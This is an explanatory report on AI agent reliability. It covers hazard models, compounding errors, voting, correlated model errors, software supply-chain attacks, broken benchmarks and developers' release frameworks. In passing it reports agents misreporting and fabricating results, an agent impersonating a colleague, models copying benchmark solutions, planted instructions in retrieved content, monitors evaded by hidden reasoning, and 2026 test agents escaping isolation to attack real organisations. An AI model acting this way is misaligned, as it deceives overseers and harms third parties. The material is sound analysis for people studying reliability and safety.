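If an agent fails many short tasks but still completes a fair number of long ones, its hazard seems to fall as it works. Analysts can describe this with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^κ]

where s sets the time scale. With κ at 1 this is the half-life rule, and with κ below 1 the hazard falls over time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Hamilton fitted such curves in January 2026 and found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. In February, Ord changed his mind, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that has got through the first hour of a job is safer in the second.

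Zhao's preprint of November 2026 proves that the curve can't support this conclusion. Each point on the curve comes from a different set of tasks, and METR never observes one task at two lengths. The pumps' falling failure rate in the previous section was misleading in the same way.

A hypothetical agent shows how this could happen with METR's figures. Suppose it never fails on half of its tasks, whatever their length, and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the other half. It then completes 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, matching both figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The hazard is constant within every task, but nearly all the long tasks it completes come from the easy half.

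Zhao makes the point general by giving each task its own difficulty Z, so that an agent completes it with probability

exp[−Z(t/s)^k]

Within a task, the hazard rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. METR fits its results with the curve 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]. Zhao proves that, with a suitable mix of difficulties, any k of at least β produces exactly this curve, so the curve only sets a lower limit on k. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is below 1, and the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio is 0.09 and β is about 0.58.

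The shape of the curve matters a great deal to anyone who needs high reliability. The half-life rule gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve, extended to 99%, gives about seven seconds. A hospital that needs 99% reliability can't use the 50% and 80% horizons to choose between these figures, so it has to run many short tasks and count the failures.

### What a second run adds

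Running the same task twice supplies some of the missing information. If the two runs are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed, they both succeed with probability

exp[−2Z(t/s)^k] = exp[−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k]

The right-hand side is the chance of one success on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, succeeding at two one-hour tasks is as likely as succeeding at one two-hour task. The matching task is longer than two hours if the hazard falls and shorter if it rises. The analyst can make this comparison without knowing how hard any task is.

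METR has published the results of individual runs for its older task suite and for a newer one of 228 tasks. Zhao found no model in either suite with statistically significant evidence of a falling hazard. In the older data, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5. The newer data are less clear. Nine of the ten leading models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people and excluded those whose length METR had estimated.

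These results assume that difficulty varies in the same way among short tasks as among long ones, that METR's type of curve is right, and that runs of the same task don't share accidents such as a server fault. Zhao reduced the risk of shared accidents by comparing runs from different batches. Calling the result a rising hazard also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task. If it isn't, the same numbers could mean that a task's difficulty for agents grows faster than the time it takes people.

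AI assistants did much of the mathematics in this preprint, though Zhao checked the proofs. The negative result, that a flattening curve doesn't require a falling hazard, is more secure because a single example like the 37-minute agent is enough to show it. To settle what happens within tasks, researchers would need to give agents the same task at several lengths.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

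Sinha and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in which they controlled every step. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on, which the product rule doesn't account for.

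To find out why, the researchers changed the record of earlier answers that the model sees at each turn, making a chosen share of them wrong. Even with a perfect record, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Length had little effect on very large models. But wrong answers in the record made all of these models less accurate, and greater size did not help. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a record with many wrong answers is likely to continue with another one.

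Models that write out their reasoning before answering, often called thinking models, did not show this effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns helped the other models, but telling them to check their answers solved only part of the problem. The models date from 2025 and the task is artificial, although the researchers also report the effect on more realistic benchmarks. The leading models in METR's data include thinking models such as o3 and GPT-5, so if their hazard does rise during a task, old errors in the context are probably not the main reason.

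### How real runs go wrong

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent at a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

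Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together, mostly to answer research questions. In each run, they looked for the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure. In 42% of runs, this was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 26% an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never did. In the 88 runs where they could measure the fault's position, it occurred a median of 18% of the way through.

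That figure may overstate how dangerous the first part of a task is, because a fault can make a run longer. If an agent goes wrong at step 10 of a 20-step task and then repeats itself until step 55, the fault occurs 18% of the way through the run, even though the agent was halfway through the task.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief that had undermined the old one.

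These shares don't show how often agents recover, because Wang and colleagues studied only failures. A run in which an agent read the evidence and corrected itself would probably have succeeded, so it would not be in the sample. An AI model, Claude, annotated the runs. The researchers have no measure of how well people would agree with its annotations, but they did compare them with existing human labels of the decisive mistake in the same 88 runs. Claude's earliest fault was within one step of the human choice in 59% of the runs and came later than the human choice in 11 runs. This comparison supports the claim that faults enter early better than it supports the finer categories.

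Some failures started outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labelers blamed a different agent for 21 of them, usually the one that searched the web.

### Succeeding every time

Average accuracy doesn't show whether an agent that succeeds at a task today will succeed at it again tomorrow. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs. Two invented agents with the same accuracy show how much they can differ:

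| | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The first agent suits work where someone can try five times and recognize the right answer, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. The second suits a hospital, because the hospital can learn which requests the agent can't handle and send those to a receptionist.

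Real agents seem to fall between the two. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that METR's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Merlet Echavarría, also cited by Zhao, calculated a time horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four. The ordinary horizon was about 2.4 times as long, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times as long.

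Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into twelve measures under four headings:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** is whether the agent copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
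- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

The outcome consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. The first agent in the table gets 0.36 and the second gets 1. An agent that always fails also gets 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

One study tested 15 models released over 24 months on 165 general research questions and 26 customer-service requests, running each task five times. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the research questions. Outcomes stayed inconsistent even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the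 request. This is a concern for a hospital that uses an agent to book appointments, because patients word the same request differently.

Recent models are better at judging how often they will be right overall. On the research questions, though, they haven't improved at telling which answers are wrong, which someone deciding what to check would need to know. Recent models also broke fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster. How to calculate that average is partly a matter of judgment, and with 26 customer-service tasks and one software set-up per benchmark, small differences between models may not mean much.

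### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that voting on small steps can let an unreliable model complete a very long task without error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make its first error after about 1,000 moves on average.

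Each call to the model covered a single move. The model saw the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

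1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

With p at 0.999 and k at 3, the vote picks a wrong move at about one step in a billion, so the system has a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a longer task needs few extra votes per step. The researchers used a lead of three and a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

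The formula assumes that the answers to a step are independent, but they were not quite independent. If they had been, the first two answers would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. This happened more often, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system therefore discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong when it produced one. This considerably reduced the number of moves on which both answers were wrong.

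Small steps are essential to the method. At 99% accuracy per step, a call that covers 1,000 steps gets every step right about once in 23,000 attempts, so voting on whole answers of that length would take roughly 23,000 times as much computation as voting step by step. This may be why Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority votes, since they combined final outputs and did not restart each step with a clean record.

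The puzzle is also unusually well suited to voting. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, each step had one right answer, and a short description of the disks contained everything the next call needed. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve it too. Their experiment showed that a model can carry out a plan over a million steps with enough votes, but it didn't test whether a model can make the plan.

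Claims about voting in business software need more caution. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, calculates that five agents, each with a 5% error rate, make a wrong majority decision 0.11% of the time, and that using up to 13 agents can reduce this to 3.4 per million. Both figures assume independent errors. If a tenth of the errors are shared, as in the earlier example of backups, five agents are wrong about 0.6% of the time, and adding more agents cannot reduce the rate below 0.5%, or 5,000 per million. Copies of one model are especially likely to share errors.

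### Checks, retries and going back

Instead of voting, a system can check each result and try again if the check fails. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out how good the check has to be. Let ρ be the chance that it rejects an attempt, R the number of attempts allowed per step, and α the share of accepted results that are wrong. The chance of completing N steps correctly is then at least

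[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

Allowing more attempts makes the system less likely to run out of them, but it doesn't change α, because a wrong result that passes the check stays in the chain. For 95% reliability over 100 steps, α must be below about 1 in 2,000. If the agent is right 99% of the time and the check never rejects a right answer, the check must catch about 95% of wrong answers to meet that target. Catching 90% would still raise success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. These results are theoretical, and the paper's experiments used a different procedure and don't test them.

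Measured results suggest that a check works best when it uses something outside the model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. In one benchmark, agents plan trips that must meet many conditions. GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models about 10%. The best system that combined models with separate programs to check the conditions reached about 65%. These models are old, and the systems compared differ in more than one way. In another study, neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably helped ten leading agents, partly because they couldn't tell which attempts had worked.

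Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's state to just before the first fault would have been enough to fix only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have started again with the same problem. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgments. Nearly all the runs left outside systems unchanged, so they give no evidence about tasks like booking, where restoring the agent's state would not recover a lost slot.

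Engineers can also have ordinary software do some of the steps instead of the model. Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) describe *GraphFlow*, a system from the company MedFlow in which an agent chooses among workflows that people have approved, and ordinary software carries them out. An early version completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs at three clinical sites, and the failures the company observed came from connections to other systems. However, a completed run can still be incorrect, and this version lacked the formal verification that the design is meant to add.

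These remedies suit part of the booking agent's work. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether a slot is free before and after the booking, with less computation than any vote, because the question has an exact answer. But the agent also has to decide whether "I may be late" is a request to cancel. Five copies of the model may all misread the message the same way, and no database contains the right answer. For that step, the agent should send the patient one more text message to ask.

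## Unverified dependencies and shared weak points in AI systems

A text message asking a patient to confirm a cancellation goes through a service that the hospital didn't build. The team counted 20 parts in its booking agent, but those parts depend on others it didn't list, such as the data the developer used to train the language model and the packages that each connector loads. Many of these unlisted parts support several of the 20, so one fault can disable parts that look separate on a block diagram.

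### What the agent depends on

| Dependency | What the hospital can check today | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Any summary the developer has published | What the data contained, and whether anyone planted misleading examples |
| Model weights | For a downloaded model, that the file is the one the developer released | That the model has no bad habits that appear only in rare situations |
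| Serving software | Answers to a fixed set of requests, repeated over time | How the provider routes requests and runs the model on its chips |
| Third-party packages | Names, versions, signatures and known weaknesses | That nobody has broken into the authors' accounts or build machines |
| Tool connectors | Data formats, permissions and trial bookings | That the calendar's supplier won't change its behavior without notice |
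| Retrieved content | Source and date | That the text is right and contains no planted instructions |
| Test environment | Network limits and the address of every target | That it resembles real use |
| Graders | A sample of grades, compared with human judgment | All the other grades |
| Monitors | Whether they catch planted errors | Whether they catch errors that nobody thought to plant |

The checks in the middle column mostly confirm that a part is the expected one, or that it worked on a sample. How much the hospital can check also depends on how it gets the model. It can keep an exact copy for years if it downloads the weights, but if it sends requests to a provider, it has no file to compare, and the provider can change the serving software at any time.

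Outsiders can probably change retrieved content more easily than anything else in the table. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers planted text in an agent's sources or memory and used it to steer the agent's later actions. The test environments, graders and monitors in the last three rows need special care because the hospital uses them to check everything else, and a faulty grader can make every other part look sound.

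### What a signature proves

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a product and their versions. When someone finds a weakness in a package, a hospital that uses the product can check the list to see whether it is affected. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the hash. A digital signature ties the hash to whoever holds a private key. A provenance attestation is a signed record of which build system made the file and from which source code.

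Valid signatures and attestations are good evidence that a file came from the stated source and that nobody has altered it since, but they are no evidence that the program behaves correctly. If a developer signs its model weights, the hospital can confirm that it has the developer's model, but that model may still read "I may be late" as a request to cancel.

Evidence of origin can also mislead if an attacker gets inside the build system. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes an attack on 11 May 2026 that compromised 84 releases of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of web development tools. The malicious code spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the AI developer Mistral's name. The attackers used a legitimate credential to publish through the projects' own build pipelines, so the packages carried cryptographically valid attestations.

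SLSA is a standard that grades how well a build system resists tampering. Several reports said that the malicious packages had attestations at its Level 3. The SLSA project objects that the build platform did not meet Level 3's isolation requirements. That is a fair defence of the standard, but a customer who checked only the signature would have seen a pass. The customer also needed to know how well the platform isolated its builds, which is much harder to check from outside.

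In another case, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that lets software call many different language models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that two malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026, and that the compromise probably began with Trivy, a security scanner LiteLLM ran on its own code. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software, were unaffected because the bundle fixed the version of each package in advance. Fixing versions protects against a bad new release but keeps old faults in place until someone updates.

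### Three faults at one provider

Genuine parts from a careful company can still fail together. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some users of its Claude models got worse answers in August and early September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Once a user's request went to a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

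The second fault came from a bad setting that Anthropic installed on some servers on 25 August. It occasionally made the model put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or make an obvious syntax error in code.

An earlier workaround had hidden the third fault. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the serving software then picks from the likely ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before and after the method, and on whether debugging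 tools were switched on.

An engineer reviewing these changes one at a time could easily have approved them. Spreading work across servers is routine, and the precision mismatch needed fixing. Each change caused damage through its interaction with something already in the system.

Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases, but these checks missed the three faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the evaluations did not detect the damage. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

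A small fault can be hard to detect. Suppose a model answers 5% of requests badly when they reach the right server and 15% when they reach the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.08%. Detecting that rise with the same error limits as in the earlier canary example takes about 800,000 graded answers. A test made up of requests that the model always answers correctly without the fault would need only about 3,700, provided the fault still causes bad answers to a tenth of the misrouted ones. This is a good reason to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on live systems, as Anthropic decided to do.

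### When the test itself is broken

Developers also depend on benchmarks that other people wrote. In SWE-bench Pro, a model receives a request to change a real software project, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended this benchmark after finding its predecessor unreliable, but it withdrew the recommendation in July.

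The reason was an audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined those tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the counts exclude any broken tasks that the filter missed.

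Most of the broken tasks were unfair to the model because the request was vague or misleading, or because the hidden tests required details missing from the request. Others were too easy to pass because the tests barely checked the new feature. The engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. OpenAI's figure is much higher, but it also counts tests that are too lax. Without those, OpenAI's two reviews give 23% and 25%, close to the top of the audit's range.

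The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. At most about 69 of these had lax tests. The model must have passed the rest even though the request or the tests were unfair, and it could have done so by guessing what the tests checked for or remembering the published solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

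Which test errors are dangerous depends on how the score is used. A lax test overstates a model's abilities, which could mislead a hospital that plans to rely on the model, while an unfair test understates them, which could mislead a developer checking whether the model has become dangerous. OpenAI uses such results in its decisions about deployment and safety, so it has to guard against both kinds of error.

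### Different models, same mistakes

Many teams use one language model to grade the answers of another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that these graders give too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also gives too little credit to more accurate models, because it can't recognize the right answer to a question it would have got wrong.

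Such shared mistakes are common. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another set of questions with more options, 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

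Faulty questions may explain some of the pattern among accurate models. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing an error. Faulty questions probably don't explain most of the pattern, because weaker models also matched far more often than chance.

Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weak models also lower the vote's score, so shared errors only partly explain why it scored lower than the best model.

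*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. If the three are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were unrelated. The errors of any good forecasters would be somewhat correlated, since an event nobody could foresee makes them all wrong in the same direction. But the paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

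The clearest measurements come from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which reports 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to a second. The first agent always used the same model, and the second used either that model or a different one. A fixed program scored the results, so no AI grader could add shared errors of its own.

| Model behind the second agent | Missions where either agent failed | Missions where both failed | Share |
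|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,418 | 2,177 | 90% |
| Different model, same company | 3,112 | 2,289 | 74% |
| Different model, different company | 2,501 | 1,987 | 79% |

When both agents used the same model, they failed on 39% and 37% of missions. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. A second agent meant to catch the first one's mistakes would therefore add very little. However, the overlap helps a chain that needs both agents to succeed. Both succeeded on 60% of missions, compared with the 38% expected if their failures were independent.

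Using a different model reduced the dependence, but choosing one from a different company did not consistently reduce it further. The 74% in the second row looks better than the 79% in the third mainly because the second-row model was weaker and often failed alone. Some of the overlap could come from the handoff, since bad work from the first agent makes the second one's job harder. But Bhardwaj and colleagues saw the same effect when the agents worked side by side without seeing each other's output. Their preprint relies mostly on Mistral's models, and its agents failed far more often than would be acceptable in a hospital, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

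Failures in code written by different models are also correlated. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs in a vote, that share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

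When several models vote on an answer, the vote counter can also fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official web pages and list the hazard warnings for nine chemicals. On the chemicals with several warnings, the best model never failed in 70 runs, the middle one failed 7 times in 69 and the worst failed 30 times in 70. A majority vote failed once in 70, so voting protected against the weaker models but did not clearly beat the best one. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a vote counter that failed 5% of the time would remove most of the vote's advantage over the middle model. All seven of the middle model's failures involved one chemical, so the sample is small for estimating how the models' errors overlap.

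A hospital that wants a second model to check the first should run both on the same requests and count how often they fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that teams should repeat such measurements whenever either model is updated. It also points out that a group of models still judges the work against a specification that none of them wrote. If one of the hospital's written rules is wrong, every model will apply it.

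### Four safeguards and one shared cause

Developers often answer doubts about one safeguard by adding another. Suppose the booking agent has four safeguards against bad cancellation requests, and each misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, one bad request in 10,000 gets past all four. But if all four rely on the same patient records, and errors in those records defeat them together on 1% of bad requests, at least one in 100 gets through.

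| Safeguards | Misses per 10,000 bad requests, independent | With a shared cause in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 182 |
| 3 | 10 | 107 |
| 4 | 1 | 101 |

Each safeguard still misses 10% in total, so a tenth of its misses are shared. As with the backups in the earlier beta-factor example, reducing the shared cause would help far more than adding another safeguard.

A shared fraction of one tenth is optimistic for safeguards built on the same model. If four such safeguards overlapped as much as the same-model agents in Bhardwaj and colleagues' study, the four together would miss nearly as many requests as one alone. The hospital would do better to combine safeguards that work in different ways, such as a model that reads the message, ordinary code that checks the calendar, and a patient who can object. Even these can depend on the same assumption about the system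 around them.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, records that the company realized on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

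METR investigated the agents' behavior and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The 1,200 runs were not independent tests of the containment, because one agent could help all the others by sharing a discovery.

Other developers had similar problems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Pan and colleagues also cite an August report from the UK AI Security Institute about unsanctioned agent behavior during cyber testing, and one from Meta about an outside company's test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several developers, published its findings on recent incidents on the same day as Meta. A mistake in a shared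 contractor's standard set-up can affect tests for all the developers that use it, however carefully each one checks its own systems.

The testers had relied on several safeguards at once. The network was supposed to keep the agents inside the test, the targets were supposed to be simulated, and monitoring was supposed to reveal anything unexpected in time. Pan and colleagues list exposed network paths, real targets, excessive permissions and late detection among the problems in the reported incidents, and note that ordinary safeguards had been reduced or disabled. Testers have a sensible reason to do this when measuring dangerous skills, because they can't learn what a model could do if it refuses to attack anything.

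However, switching off one safeguard because another is in place makes the two dependent. In normal use, a model's refusals and the limits on its network access might fail for different reasons. In these tests, people weakened the refusals because they believed the network limits and simulated targets would contain any harm. When that belief was wrong, little was left to stop the agents. Multiplying the usual failure rates of the two safeguards would have greatly underestimated the chance of both failing.

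The hospital could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose the team tests the booking agent on a practice calendar and turns off text messages so that patients won't get confusing notices. If someone has left the connector pointing at the real calendar, the agent will cancel real appointments and the patients won't hear about it. The team could prevent this by having a separate program check the calendar's address before every run. It could also send the text messages to its own phones instead of turning them off, so that a message with a real patient's name would reveal the mistake.

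## How AI developers decide whether to release a model

The test incidents of July 2026 happened while the models were still inside their developers' systems. A developer therefore has to decide several times how far to trust a model, and public release is the last of these decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now makes these decisions.

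### OpenAI's three stages

In the first stage, research, OpenAI trains and tests a model in sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what it can reach. In the second, employees use the model for practical work, and in the third, people and organizations outside the company can use it. A model can't move to the next stage without a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

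OpenAI arranges its protections in four layers, so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. It relies on different layers at different stages. During training, it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because nobody yet knows how well the model's behavior matches what people intend (its alignment). It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system.

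Sandboxing helps less once people want to use the model. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring.

These layers partly depend on each other. Monitors work best when a model writes out its reasoning, including any intention to cheat. If training taught a model both to cheat and to leave that intention out of its written reasoning, alignment and monitoring would fail together. OpenAI evaluates how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before deployment, which is a good way to check for this.

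Holding back a public release deals with only some of the risk. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, and that its staff were using the stronger one heavily. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. This pause keeps outsiders from misusing a new model, but it doesn't by itself protect Anthropic's own systems from a model that its employees are already using.

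### Capability thresholds and safeguard tests

Most developers' frameworks are built on a conditional promise. As *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes it, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they aren't. People who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on what to do if they arrive.

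OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, a model reaches Critical if it can find and use previously unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

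A model at the High capability level needs adequate safeguards before external deployment, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Testers must therefore measure both what the model can do and how well the safeguards stop people from using it for harm. An error in the capability test can make the safeguard test seem unnecessary.

Passing safeguard tests is weaker evidence than passing the reliability tests described earlier, where 3,000 successful ordinary bookings mean the next one will probably succeed too. A model that has resisted 3,000 attempts to trick it may still fail against the next attacker, because attackers look for whatever the testers didn't try and share it once they find it. The failure-free formula assumes that tests and real use draw from the same mix of inputs, which is false when someone chooses the inputs to cause a failure.

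Developers therefore compare their own testers with the strongest attackers they can recruit. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as the hundreds of participants combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the comparison can't show how many weaknesses both the system and the participants missed, or how either would compare with a government's hackers.

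### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a board committee oversees these decisions. For individual stages, the November post says only that the advisory group "may" review the determinations.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, relies more on periodic reports than on fixed rules. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, can each block a major advance in capability. Thezvi considers the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

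The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels and uses earlier warning thresholds to detect when a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model externally. For some levels concerning AI research, it also does so before large-scale internal use.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
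|---|---|---|---|
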